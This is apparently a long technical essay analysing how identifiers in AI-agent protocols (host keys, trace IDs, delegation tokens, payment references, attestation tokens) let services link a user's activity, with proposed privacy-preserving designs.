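Agent Auth Protocol is a separate project with a confusingly similar name. Better Auth's *Agent Auth* is one implementation and, according to its documentation, is not yet stable. The specification, *Agent Auth Protocol* by de Campos and Engida, defines two identities. An agent is one conversation, task or session, so two chats in the same application count as two agents. A host is the lasting environment in which agents run, such as a coding assistant on a particular laptop. The host has a key pair, which the software uses to register each new agent with each service.

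The agent identity limits tracking rather well, both across services and over time. Each service issues its own agent ID when it registers the agent, so the clinic and the job board have no common ID to compare. The ID is also temporary. In the specification's example settings for a service, an agent becomes permanently unusable after seven days.

The host key removes most of that benefit. Agent Auth Protocol's *Privacy* page states that a host uses the same key pair at every server, so two colluding servers, such as a bank and a shop, can tell that the same client environment connects to both. For agents that act on someone's behalf, a host may be linked to at most one user, so in practice the key identifies a person. Servers that compare host keys can link the week's errands without using the four agent IDs.

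The page calls this a "deliberate design trade-off" and gives two reasons. A shared identity lets servers build up trust in a host from its behaviour over time, and it leaves client software with only one key to manage. The first reason justifies a common key only if services share reputations with one another. A clinic can remember whether a host behaved well last month by using a key that stays the same at the clinic, without the pharmacy seeing that key. To share reputations, services would have to exchange records about individual hosts, which is the linking that the user wants to prevent. The second reason is fair but modest, since the same page describes a way to derive a separate key for each server from one secret. Clients have to choose that option, and most developers will keep the default.

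The host key also links actions within one service. In De Campos and Engida's design, a user can switch a host to another account, and the host keeps its key and server-side ID. The service can therefore tell that both accounts were used on the same device. This may reveal that a couple shares a laptop, or link two accounts that one person wanted to keep separate.

Services can also tie earlier activity to a user. The protocol allows autonomous agents, which act without a user's involvement. If the host is later linked to a user, the service must attribute to that user the history of every autonomous agent still active under that host. Suppose an agent searches the job board autonomously for six weeks, and the user then opens an account to apply for one job. The service could then attribute all of those searches to the user. According to the privacy page, users may not know what the agent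 did before the link, and services should show them that history before linking. The user can then decline the link, but the service already holds the history under one host key.

### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

Some identifiers never appear in the agent's request, because a company between the agent and the site creates them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) described servers that see only intermediaries where they used to see users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can use a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same agent.

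The November Hashed User ID is presumably the same identifier that Lee introduced earlier as a fraud-prevention tool in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, since the name and purpose match. In October, Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presented a dashboard for investigating accounts with that identifier.

Cloudflare's servers, which handle a visitor's request before the site does, compute the user identifier by hashing the value in the username field when someone logs in. Lee describes the result as a per-domain identifier that stays stable for a given username on a given customer's application, and adds that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself as part of the service. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes the identifier as unique to the customer's zone, Cloudflare's term for a domain and its settings. Site owners have to switch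 the feature on, and Cloudflare states that other customers can't access a site's user profiles.

So the value differs from site to site. A user who logs in to the clinic and the pharmacy with the same email address gets two different IDs, unless one company runs both under a single domain.

What remains open is how Cloudflare makes them differ. Neither Lee's announcement nor the documentation names the function or mentions a secret key. Both use "hashed" and "encrypted" for the same operation, although encryption, unlike hashing, is reversible with the right key. Two plausible constructions would look like this:

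```
public input:  hash("clinic.example" + username)
secret key:    keyed_hash(secret for clinic.example, username)
```

If Cloudflare uses the first, anyone who obtains both sites' IDs can match the two logs with the same guessing attack that works on an ordinary hashed email address. If it uses the second, only Cloudflare or someone who steals its keys can match them.

The difference matters less to the two sites, which already store the username and could compare it directly, than to anyone who sees their logs but not their accounts. Site owners can have Cloudflare pass the ID to their own servers, and from there it may reach an analytics supplier or a thief who copies the log files. A designer who relies on the IDs being separate should ask Cloudflare which construction it uses.

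Cloudflare differs from all of these parties because, if it handles traffic for both the clinic and the pharmacy, the username passes through its systems at each login, whichever hash function is used. Cloudflare says it doesn't keep the username, and the earlier requirement that an intermediary may not link visits would depend on Cloudflare keeping that promise.

The ID also has a narrow reach because it depends on a username. A visitor who searches the job board without an account shouldn't get an ID. An agent that arrives with an OAuth token doesn't type a username into the clinic's login form either, and the method Cloudflare describes doesn't clearly cover that case. When an agent does log in, the site already knows which account it is serving. With the ID, the site can see more of how that account behaves, but the ID adds little to the site's ability to link the account to anything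 elsewhere.

### Contact details and card references in Visa's protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the signing approach of Web Bot Auth to shopping, so the tracking risk from its signatures also depends on how many people share a key. The shopper data sent with the request is a larger risk. With the shopper's consent, an agent can give a merchant their email address, phone number, loyalty number or Payment Account Reference.

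A user's email address or phone number, hashed or not, is the same at every merchant that receives it. A user can give each merchant a different email alias, but few people have a separate phone number for each one.

A loyalty number normally belongs to one merchant. A pharmacy, for example, has no use for an airline's frequent-flyer number. But hotels and car rental firms often record frequent-flyer numbers to credit miles, and some schemes issue one card for many unrelated shops. The tester therefore needs the programme's list of partners to check this field.

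The Payment Account Reference is a 29-character value that lets shops recognise when payments with different numbers came from the same card. When someone adds a card to a phone wallet or saves it with an online shop, the card network often replaces the card number with a payment token, a substitute number that works only on that device or at that shop. Thieves can do little with a stolen token. But a shop may see one number when a customer pays by phone and another when they pay on its website, and can't tell from the numbers alone that both came from one card. That complicates refunds, loyalty points and fraud checks. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, therefore created the reference, which is attached to the card account and to every token made from it. Nobody can pay with the reference or work out the card number from it.

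The reference is also the same at every merchant. Suppose the user pays the airline through a phone wallet and the pharmacy with a saved card, and gives each a different email address. The merchants see different payment tokens, but if both receive the reference, they can still match the purchases exactly. Payment tokens had made card numbers less useful for linking purchases, and the reference makes linking possible again for every merchant that receives it.

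The payment reference may add little for the airline and the pharmacy, because both know the customer's name. The job board is a greater concern, though it only needs to handle a payment if it sells something, such as a subscription that shows salaries. If the user buys that with the card they used for the airline and the agent passes the reference, both services hold the same value. They can then match their records, which breaks the requirement that no service may link its records to the job search. Paying with a second card would avoid this, although the card network and the bank that issued the card can still see their own customer's payments.

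User consent doesn't prevent this linking. A user who agrees to share the payment reference with the airline has probably not considered that the pharmacy also holds it, and the two companies can compare their copies later without contacting the user again. A consent screen that offered to "share your payment reference" would be accurate, but most people wouldn't learn from it that companies can use the reference to link records about them.

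### The fields compared

The table assumes a product with 50 million users and a user who keeps the same agent, device and card all week. The last column shows how many people could have produced a given value, before a service narrows the group by city, time or type of errand.

| Field | Who can link with it | Anonymity set |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key, one for the whole product | Nobody can separate users by it | 50 million, or far fewer for a small operator |
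| Web Bot Auth key, one per user | Any services that compare logs | 1 |
| Web Bot Auth key, one per errand | Services visited during that errand | 1 within the errand; the key links nothing between errands |
| AAuth agent identifier | Any services that compare logs, even after a key change | 1 |
| AAuth agent key | Any services that compare logs, until the key changes | 1 |
| AAuth person server address (`ps`) | Any services, but only weakly if many people use the server | Everyone on that server; 1 if the user hosts it |
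| AAuth user `sub`, different at each service | One service over time; the person server across services | 1 at that service |
| Agent Auth host key | Any services that compare logs; one service across several accounts | 1, or the people who share a device |
| Agent Auth agent ID | The service that assigned it | 1, for as long as the agent lasts |
| Cloudflare Hashed User ID | One site over time; Cloudflare across sites; possibly anyone who can guess usernames | 1 account |
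| Email address or phone number, hashed or not | All merchants that receive it | 1, or a household that shares it |
| Loyalty number | The merchant that issued it and its partners | 1 member |
| Payment Account Reference | All merchants that receive it; the card network | The people who use that card account, usually 1 |

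## Checking task IDs, trace IDs and delegation records

Even if an agent uses a different pseudonym at every service, the services can still link its user's activity if the agent sends them all the same job identifier. One job often runs on several companies' computers, each of which keeps its own log. To find where a failure happened, engineers usually create a random value when the job starts, send it with every request and write it in every log, so that one search finds all the entries. They call this value a trace ID. A task ID is similar, but it marks the steps of one job that someone has given to an agent.

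Investigators want to join the same logs to find out how a mistake happened. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Unless the records connect the instruction to the booking, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

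Two services can link their records of a user by matching a random ID, although developers tend to regard such IDs as harmless because they contain nothing about the user. A typical trace ID has 128 bits, so two unrelated tasks will practically never share one. If the job board and the airline both logged `9f3c...`, they worked on the same task. Since a personal agent's task normally has one user and the airline knows that user's name, the job board could learn it by comparing logs with the airline.

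How many of a user's requests a task ID links depends on what the agent treats as one task. If the user gives four separate instructions during the week, each can have its own ID, and the IDs don't connect them. If the user says on Monday, "Get me ready for Wednesday's interview", the agent may send the same ID to a clinic, a job board, an airline and a pharmacy.

### Values that mark a job or a session

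The table lists the main values to look for.

| Value | Who creates it | Where it goes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent task ID | The agent that receives the job | Between that agent and its caller | One task |
| Agent2Agent context ID | Usually the receiving agent | Between that agent and its caller | Several related tasks |
| Model Context Protocol session ID | The server | Between that server and its client | Until either side ends the session |
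| W3C trace ID | The first system to record the job | Every system to which someone forwards it | Usually one request or job |
| Transaction token `txn` | One company's token service | Services inside that company | One transaction |
| AAuth mission hash | Computed from the mission that the person server approves | Services the agent contacts for that mission | Until the mission ends |
| AGTP Agent-ID and Owner-ID | The platform that registers the agent | Every service, on every request | The agent's lifetime |

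Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one company's agent hand work to another's. Its task IDs are of little use for tracking a caller across services, because each receiving agent creates its own. The clinic's agent and the job board's agent would give the same caller two unrelated values. Context IDs group several tasks, and some agents accept one that the caller supplies, so a careless caller could send the same context ID to both. A2A's privacy advice is mostly general, such as sharing no more data than necessary. Its guidance for companies also recommends forwarding W3C trace headers, which can give both services the same value even when their task IDs differ.

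In the 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, a server can issue a session ID when a client connects, and the client returns it with each later request. The ID works much like a cookie that only one website can read. Two servers issue different IDs, but a company that runs both can compare its own records. The protocol's guidance on session IDs deals mainly with attackers who steal an ID to take over a session, and much less with tracking. The maintainers have since discussed removing sessions from the connection layer, so a tester should check which version a product uses.

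The W3C, which sets many of the web's standards, defines the trace ID in its Trace Context specification. The ID travels in a header like this one:

```
traceparent: 00-9f3c52...-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The long value in the middle is the trace ID, and the one after it identifies the step that sent the request. The specification bans personal information from the header and acknowledges that a recipient could link calls within one transaction. It calls the header's privacy risks theoretical rather than practical, but lets a system remove them by restarting the trace with a new ID. Kühlewind and Birkholz disagree, writing that the same identifiers already support account profiling and hostile reconnaissance in ordinary tracing systems.

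For agents, the second view seems more realistic, because common tracing libraries add the `traceparent` header to outgoing requests automatically and the developer may not know that it leaves the company. Testers should therefore look for this header early when they compare the requests at their two test sites. They should send the agent to both sites within a single job, because separate jobs normally have separate trace IDs and testers would miss the problem.

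OAuth Transaction Tokens carry a `txn` value that identifies a whole chain of calls. Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP* that these tokens work within one trust domain, meaning the systems under one authority, such as the airline's own booking, seating and payment services. Outsiders learn nothing from `txn` while it stays within that domain. It becomes a shared identifier if the airline copies it into a request to a partner or sends its logs to a supplier that also works for the job board. The privacy advice in earlier versions of the Transaction Tokens draft focused on other data. It suggested, for example, obscuring a user's IP address with a salted hash. That hash is open to the same guessing attack as a hashed email address, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses.

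AAuth's missions give services a shared identifier for a user's task. The agent proposes a mission, and the user approves it through the person server. In drafts from the first half of 2026, the agent then sends services the person server's address and a hash of the approved mission. A detailed mission with an exact approval time would be hard to guess from its hash, but every service involved in the mission receives the same hash. A designer can limit this by asking for a separate mission for each errand, though the user then has to approve each one. This helps only if the agent's own identifier also changes, and AAuth normally keeps that stable. It also helps to check which AAuth a product uses, because *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) found two independent proposals with that name. The one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White extends OAuth instead.

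### AGTP puts the owner on every request

AGTP, a proposed protocol for agent traffic, creates the most thorough record and the worst for privacy. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) combines ten identifiers so that a regulator can reconstruct everything an agent did. The Agent-ID is a hash of the document that registers the agent and never changes. The Owner-ID identifies the person or organisation accountable for the agent, and can be a national identity number where the law allows it. An agent must send both with every request, and a service must refuse any request without an Owner-ID, so an anonymous job search is impossible. If a task has a Task-ID, the agent must send that at every step too, but it adds little to the tracking that the two permanent identifiers already allow.

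AGTP also connects records across agents. Each record an agent signs includes the hash of that agent's previous record. If an action depends on another agent's action, the record must also list the other agent's identifier and the hash of its record. An investigator, or anyone else who obtains the records, can follow these references back through any number of companies.

Hood acknowledges that someone with several records could build a profile of the owner, and offers two remedies. The registering platform may replace a person's Owner-ID with a pseudonym, but this prevents linking only if the pseudonym differs between services. Or an owner may register several agents under separate Owner-IDs. This would work if the owner kept a separate agent for each service and never used two of them under the same Task-ID, but few people would manage that by hand.

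European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many cases. One option in Hood's draft is to blank out the personal fields while preserving the chain. But each link is a hash of the complete signed record, so blanking a field changes the hash and invalidates the signature, and an investigator couldn't tell lawful erasure from tampering. For each personal field, a better design would sign only a hash of the field combined with a random value, and store the field and the random value elsewhere. The operator could then delete both without changing the signed record. Hood's draft doesn't specify a mechanism for erasure.

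None of this is a standard. The June 2026 version is an individual proposal, with an expiry date of 3 December 2026.

### Delegation records that later services can read

A shared job number tells services that their records belong together. A delegation record can also tell them who else took part and why.

OAuth token exchange lets an agent trade one token for another that it can use at the next service. The issuer can nest earlier actors inside the new token's `act` field. If the user's agent hires a travel agency, the agency's token for the airline might contain:

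```
{
  "sub": "user-48213",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-agency",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-7f2c" }
  }
}
```

The airline learns which agent hired the agency, and can compare `agent-7f2c` with another service's records long after the token has expired. Yet under the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed for information only, and services must not use them to decide whether to allow a request. The standard's privacy section recommends including only the necessary data, making the user pseudonymous or anonymous if possible, and encrypting tokens that the client shouldn't read. A designer who follows that advice would usually leave the inner `act` out of the airline's token and keep it in the issuer's log. According to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), most agent software still impersonates the user and doesn't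 send even the outer `act`.

AIP, short for Agent Identity Protocol, makes the history part of the permission itself. Prakash proposes a token that grows as the work moves from party to party. The user's system signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates further adds a signed block with its own identity, the recipient's identity, a narrower set of permissions and a reason. For a flight, an airline might receive this:

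```
Block 0  user's system
         may: search, book      budget: 300      expires: 30 min
Block 1  user's agent -> travel agency
         may: book              budget: 250
         context: "flight to job interview, medical device in cabin"
Block 2  travel agency -> airline
         may: book              budget: 220
         context: "economy return, device in cabin"
```

The airline needs the complete chain to check every signature and confirm that no block widened the permissions. It therefore learns about the interview from block 1, although block 2 contains everything it needs for the booking.

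Each added block takes only 340 to 380 bytes, and verification after five delegations took under a millisecond in Prakash's tests, so developers don't need to shorten the chain for efficiency. The reason field is mandatory, and Prakash treats an empty one as an attempt to evade audits. The verifier rejected all 100 tokens that lacked it, but this check only establishes that the field contains something. An agent could satisfy the rule by writing "see our record 551" and keeping the explanation in a private log, and the airline wouldn't learn about the interview.

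AIP's first block can also act as a job number. If the user's agent extends the same block for the job board and the travel agency, both receive the same signature. Creating a new first block for each service avoids that match, but the user's system still signs under its own identity. If that identity belongs to one household, the services can still use it to link their records.

Leaving out a global job number isn't enough to prevent tracking either. The delegation records in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) have no such number, but each record refers to its parent, and the verifier receives the entire path back to the start. Two services that receive work from the same parent record would hold the same parent reference and could use it to match their records.

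Flanagan's distinction between authority and identity applies to every earlier party in the chain. The airline probably needs to know only that the travel agency is authorized to book and will take responsibility for the booking.

### One trip with a shared ID and with a new ID at each step

Suppose the user tells the agent, "Book a cheap, refundable flight for my interview. The details are on the job board." The agent reads the date and address from the job board, then asks a travel agency for a flight. The agency books it with the airline. If everyone forwards one trace ID, the logs contain:

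```
job board       trace=9f3c   reads interview details
travel agency   trace=9f3c   cheap return flight, refundable
airline         trace=9f3c   books seat, passenger's name on ticket
```

Anyone with logs from both the job board and the airline can link the passenger's name to the job search. This breaks the requirement that no service may link its records to the search.

The alternative is to use a new random ID whenever one party hands work to another. Each party that delegates work keeps a private table that connects the ID it received to the IDs it sent:

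```
Shared with each service
job board       id=4be1
travel agency   id=c702
airline         id=18da

Kept private
operator        job 551 -> 4be1 (job board), c702 (travel agency)
travel agency   c702 -> 18da (airline)
```

The job board and the airline now have no value in common. If the travel agency shares its table with them, they can trace the airline's `18da` back to `c702`, but the job board never received `c702`. The agency and the airline still share `18da`, but they have to refer to the same booking anyway. Only the operator can connect `4be1` to `c702`, and an operator that hosts the agent can already see both visits.

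Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a version of this in their privacy section. When work passes between organisations, an opaque identifier could replace the list of earlier participants, and only the sender would know what it stands for. Engineers lose little, because the agency can keep one trace ID for its internal systems and replace it when a request leaves the company.

The new IDs must be independent of each other. A counter would give neighbouring numbers to requests from the same job, and an outsider could test guesses against a plain hash of the job number and the service's name. Some ordinary ID formats also reveal when an ID was created. AGTP, for instance, requires request IDs to be UUIDv7s or ULIDs, which both begin with the creation time in milliseconds. If an operator created all of a job's IDs in one batch, those times would nearly match, even if the agent contacted the services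 hours apart. A fully random format such as UUIDv4 avoids this.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting a common job number so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The auditor then doesn't have to ask each company in turn. The agent must encrypt the number separately for each service, with fresh randomness each time, because if every service received the same encrypted text, that text would become a shared ID. The auditor can link everything it receives, so it belongs on the list of parties that could link records.

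### How an investigator rebuilds the trip

Suppose the user receives a business-class ticket that can't be refunded. An investigator can start from the ticket:

1. The airline finds request `18da` from the travel agency, which asked for exactly that ticket.
2. The travel agency finds `18da` in its table. It came from `c702`, a request for a cheap, refundable seat.
3. The operator finds `c702` under job 551 and produces the user's instruction, which also says cheap and refundable.

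The mistake happened at the travel agency. The investigator never needed `4be1`, and the operator had no reason to mention the job board.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, supports this step-by-step approach. It describes a permission that passes from Alice to Bob, then to Carol and then to Dave. If Dave misuses it, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice doesn't need to know who Dave is. The system that logs an identifier far down the chain doesn't need to be able to interpret it, as long as the party that delegated the work can.

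The same tables help stop a job. If the user cancels, the operator withdraws `c702`, and the agency looks up `18da` and withdraws that. The tables are less useful for explaining why an agent behaved as it did. An agent may change between receiving a permission and using it, for example through a model upgrade, as Morrow (2026) pointed out in a reply to the draft's editor, Alan Karp, on a W3C mailing list. The private record should therefore include the model version at each step.

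The method depends on every party in the middle keeping its records. If the travel agency deletes its table, the airline can still prove that the agency requested the ticket, and the operator can still prove that it sent the agency a request, but nobody can show from the IDs that the two requests belong together. The investigator might match them by passenger name and time, but that won't always work. If two neighbouring parties in a longer chain have no records, the investigator may not know whom to ask next.

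A fair rule would hold the agency responsible if it can't show who gave it the instruction. That would give it a reason to keep the table for as long as customers can dispute a booking, which conflicts with the earlier requirement that the operator delete task records after a stated time. One compromise is to delete the agent's detailed activity early and keep only the table and the instruction until the dispute period ends. The user could also keep a copy.

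If the agency has the table but refuses to open it, the investigator needs a contract, a regulator or a court, and an agency in another country may ignore all of them. A global ID would let the investigator match the airline's log to the operator's without the agency, but it would also make every user easier to track, including the great majority whose trips go as planned. A global ID also can't help if nobody wrote the log entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators that collude in every role.

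An agency could also lie about what it received. This is harder if both companies sign each handover. Liu and Yu compared designs in which only the receiving company signs a delegation record with one in which both companies sign. If only the receiver signs, a thief who steals its key can invent a job from any sender. Requiring both signatures prevents this unless the thief has both keys. In a test on Amazon's cloud, all 1,000 valid paths passed, and a complete check took about 5 milliseconds on average.

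The design isn't private as it stands, because its verifier reads the whole path. But the operator and the agency could both sign and keep a receipt for `c702`, and show it only to an investigator. The agency then couldn't deny that the request included "refundable", but it could still claim that `18da` came from a different customer. To prevent this, the agency could give the airline a hash computed from `c702` and a secret random value when it makes the booking, then reveal both inputs in a dispute. Later cryptographic techniques can hide more of the chain.

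### The IETF's AUDIT discussion

The IETF is considering whether to standardise such records. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting that could lead to a working group. The plan includes a common format for records and possibly a new web header and new token fields to connect them. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at the IETF's 14–20 November meeting in San Francisco.

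The IETF's agenda for the session excluded presentations of solution drafts. It set aside 15 minutes for use cases and 30 for an open discussion of the group's scope and charter. A ten-minute architecture talk was to cover both "Privacy & Scope" and the difference between logging and auditing. The session was due to end with questions to the participants, whose answers can inform a decision on forming a working group but don't settle it. It is unclear whether a working group will be formed, and the architecture draft of September 2026 is an individual proposal without formal standing.

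In that draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz state that the identifier that joins records across services also lets those services follow a user. Its continued use reveals roughly how large a job is, references between steps reveal the job's structure, and the delegation list reveals who took part earlier. They propose using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs to correlate the records. They also warn about optional transparency logs, append-only registers that make it hard to deny a record later. Even if a company registers only a hash, the entry shows that an interaction took place at a certain time.

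The rest of the architecture, however, makes users easier to track. An agent should normally pass on the user's identity and the delegation history unchanged, and nobody may remove an earlier participant from the delegation records. The draft's sample token contains both a common trace ID and the list `["user-123", "agent-42"]`. Its field names are placeholders, but developers tend to copy examples.

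The draft leaves much of the privacy guidance to a later best-practices document, which would probably come too late to guide the choice of identifier. If services come to require a common trace ID, they may reject requests from an agent that follows the guidance and sends different ones. A working group would do better to make a new ID at each company boundary the default in the header format itself, and to require a stated reason for any identifier that crosses a boundary.

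## Checking attestation tokens

An operator's signature shows who vouches for a request, but not what program produced it. The operator may have recently changed the agent, or someone may have stolen the key. A service that wants more assurance can ask for an attestation token, which is signed evidence about the hardware or software an agent runs on.

The clinic, for example, sends the agent details of a cardiology appointment, so it may want to know that the agent is a published version, that nobody has altered the code, and that the hardware keeps the operator's staff out of the agent's memory. The job board may only want to rule out an agent modified to copy every listing.

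### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the hosted agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, which is one of many simulated computers on a single server. Monday's attestation then takes four steps.

1. As the server loads the agent's software, the processor computes a hash of it, which engineers call a measurement. If the operator changes the code, the measurement changes too.
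2. The clinic sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old token as a new one.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that never leaves it. The signed data can also include a hash of the agent's public key, which ties that key to the measured software.
4. A verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip maker, confirms the nonce and looks up the measurement in a list of known builds.

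The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* separates the role of the verifier from that of the service that relies on its result, though one company can do both jobs.

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) showed that attestation is practical for AI by running a language model on an Intel TDX server with an Nvidia GPU and attaching the attestation to the model's signed output. But attestation only establishes which code started, not that the code is harmless or that a model will follow its instructions. If the measurement leaves out the prompts, plug-ins or model that the program loads later, the operator can change those without the clinic noticing.

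The guarantee also fails if someone steals the signing key. Breckenridge and colleagues note that researchers have extracted such keys by tampering with a machine's memory hardware. Every scheme therefore needs a way to revoke keys. The main conflict between security and privacy here is that revocation is easiest when each device has its own recognisable key, which can also be used to track the device.

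### Values that identify the device

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a common format, also known as RFC 9711. No field is mandatory, so the designer decides how much a token reveals. An agent on the user's own laptop might send the job board this one on Tuesday (with invented values):

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "Qm7xV2...",
  "iat":       1796119200,
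  "ueid":      "Ah3fK0...",
  "bootseed":  "t90Lw...",
  "uptime":    412907,
  "swname":    "ExampleAgent",
  "swversion": "8.2.1"
}
```

The `ueid` identifies one manufactured device, like a serial number, and must never change, so services can use it to link everything the laptop does. The `sueids` field holds identifiers that may change at events such as a factory reset or a change of owner. The `bootseed` stays the same until the laptop restarts, and Lundblade and colleagues consider it unsuitable for any scheme meant to protect privacy.

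The `uptime` differs in every token, but subtracting it from `iat`, the time of issue, gives the second at which the laptop started. If Wednesday's token for the airline has an `iat` of 1796220000 and an `uptime` of 513707, both tokens give 1795706293. Among 50 million devices whose last restarts are spread evenly over two weeks, only about 41 started in any one second. The software version or the city could easily single out one of them.

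A device can instead give each service a different `ueid`. Lundblade and colleagues suggest creating it by hashing the real `ueid` together with the service's verified identity. This is safe only if outsiders can't guess the real `ueid`, which can be a random number of at least 128 bits, but can also be a network hardware address or a phone's IMEI number. An attacker who knows the phone model has only a million possible IMEI serial numbers to try, so they can work out the IMEI from its hash as easily as an email address from its hash, unless the device also includes a secret of its own in the hash.

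Removing the `ueid` doesn't prevent tracking if the signature still identifies the device. AMD's reports contain a chip ID, which Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes as a unique 64-byte identifier of the physical processor. The usual signing key is also specific to the chip. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the hardware derives that key from a secret unique to the chip and from its firmware versions, and AMD's website supplies the matching certificate to anyone who requests it by hardware ID.

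Intel's design has a similar problem one step further up the certificate chain. The platform's key certifies the key that signs the report, and Intel certifies the platform's key (Intel, 2024, slides). Services that keep the chain can therefore compare the platform's certificate. Testers who decode only the token's claims would miss this, so they should also compare every certificate and public key that arrives with a token at the two test sites.

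### A shared server and a user's laptop

The same chip ID can be nearly harmless on a cloud server and identify one person on a laptop.

| Value | Lasts until | Who shares it on a cloud server | Who shares it on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device ID (`ueid`), chip ID | The hardware is replaced | Everyone whose agent runs on that server | The user, perhaps a household |
| `bootseed` | The next restart | The same, if it describes the whole server | The same |
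| Device's own signing key and certificate | A firmware update or replacement, depending on the maker | Everyone whose agent runs on that server | The same |
| Agent's public key, if the token includes it | The agent changes it | Depends on how the operator assigns keys | Usually one installation |
| Software measurement | The next software update | Everyone who uses the same build | Everyone who uses the same build |

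If an operator runs agents for 50 million users on 5,000 servers, each server's chip ID works like a signing key shared by 10,000 users. The ID reveals nothing about the user if the operator picks a server at random for each errand, but it carries about 12 bits of identifying information if the operator keeps each user on one server all week, perhaps to avoid moving open sessions.

Cloud customers may be able to avoid chip-level keys. AMD offers an alternative key which, according to the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), derives from a secret shared between AMD and a cloud provider. The draft doesn't allow reports signed with that key to be classed by chip, but a designer should still check that the chip ID field is empty.

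A laptop usually attests with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that has its own permanent key. W3C's *FIDO key attestation* calls such a key a "global correlation handle", meaning that services could use it to link a user's activity. Attestation on a server assures a service that the operator hasn't altered the agent, but on a laptop it assures the service that the owner hasn't. Some users will refuse to provide that assurance, and others can't because they lack approved hardware.

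### Replacing the evidence with a short-lived result

The simplest remedy is to send the raw evidence to a verifier and give the service only the verifier's result. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) compares two ways of doing this.

In the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the service. In the background-check model, the agent gives the evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier. The service can then copy any identifiers in the evidence, unless the agent encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it. The passport model is usually better for the agent because the service never handles the evidence.

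The verifier's result should contain only what the service needs, such as "approved agent, valid for ten minutes". A more detailed result can reintroduce identifying information that the verifier removed. For example, Google gave Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype a token it had signed in place of Intel's raw evidence, but the token still contained the software measurements.

Ounsworth and Tschofenig also recommend making each result valid at only one service, so that the job board can't reuse it at the airline. Taken literally, this means telling the verifier which service the agent is using. An agent could avoid that by creating a new key for each service and asking the verifier to tie the result to the key. The job board couldn't reuse the result without the private key, and the verifier wouldn't need to know about the job board.

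The user has to trust the verifier not to keep or share records of which device received which signed result. As with batch issuance, those records can help a service trace a visit back to the device. The operator of a hosted agent can act as verifier without learning much more, because it already sees the visits, but services may not trust what it says about its own software. If the agent runs on a laptop, the verifier learns something new about the user, even if only the time they requested a token.

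Manufacturers use a closely related method for login devices, such as phones and the small security keys that people plug into computers. The manufacturer's server issues a new attestation certificate for each account. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* describes one such service, which receives only limited registration data and promises not to store it. Bindel, Gama and colleagues point out in *To attest or not to attest, this is the question* that users of such schemes have to trust the certificate server not to reveal which certificates belong to the same device. Services also depend on the server to refuse fake devices and to be online whenever someone needs it.

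Revoking a stolen key is easy with a verifier, because the verifier can still identify the device. Intel publishes a list of revoked platform certificates. A verifier that checks the list can refuse the stolen key, and results it has already issued expire within minutes.

### One key for 100,000 devices

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has a remedy that doesn't require an online verifier. The manufacturer puts the same attestation key into every device in a large batch. A service can then check that a login device is a genuine model, but can't tell from the key which device in the batch it is. According to Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, FIDO advises manufacturers to use each certificate for at least 100,000 devices.

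A key shared by 100,000 of 50 million installations still carries about 9 bits of identifying information. The airline and the job board couldn't match a user's records by the key alone, but they might be able to if they also knew the user's city.

Larger batches would protect privacy better, but they would also make each key more valuable to thieves, as Lindemann (2019) argued in a W3C discussion, and each theft more damaging. Ackermann gave the example of a manufacturer with ten million devices on one key, which would have to revoke all of them if a single device were compromised. Even with FIDO's minimum batch size, one theft leaves 100,000 owners without attestation. Bindel and colleagues note that these owners would need new devices, since the key is built into the hardware. They propose a different attestation mode that can restore security after a compromise without replacing the whole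 batch.

Users also have to trust the manufacturer to make batches as large as it claims, since nobody can check the batch size from one certificate. Langley, of Google, wrote to a W3C mailing list about security keys that appeared to break the 100,000 rule although their makers described them as certified. Chrome's developers planned to replace the attestation certificates of such keys with random ones. An agent's operator could similarly protect its users by removing any attestation whose batch size the manufacturer can't document.

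### Proving membership without showing a key

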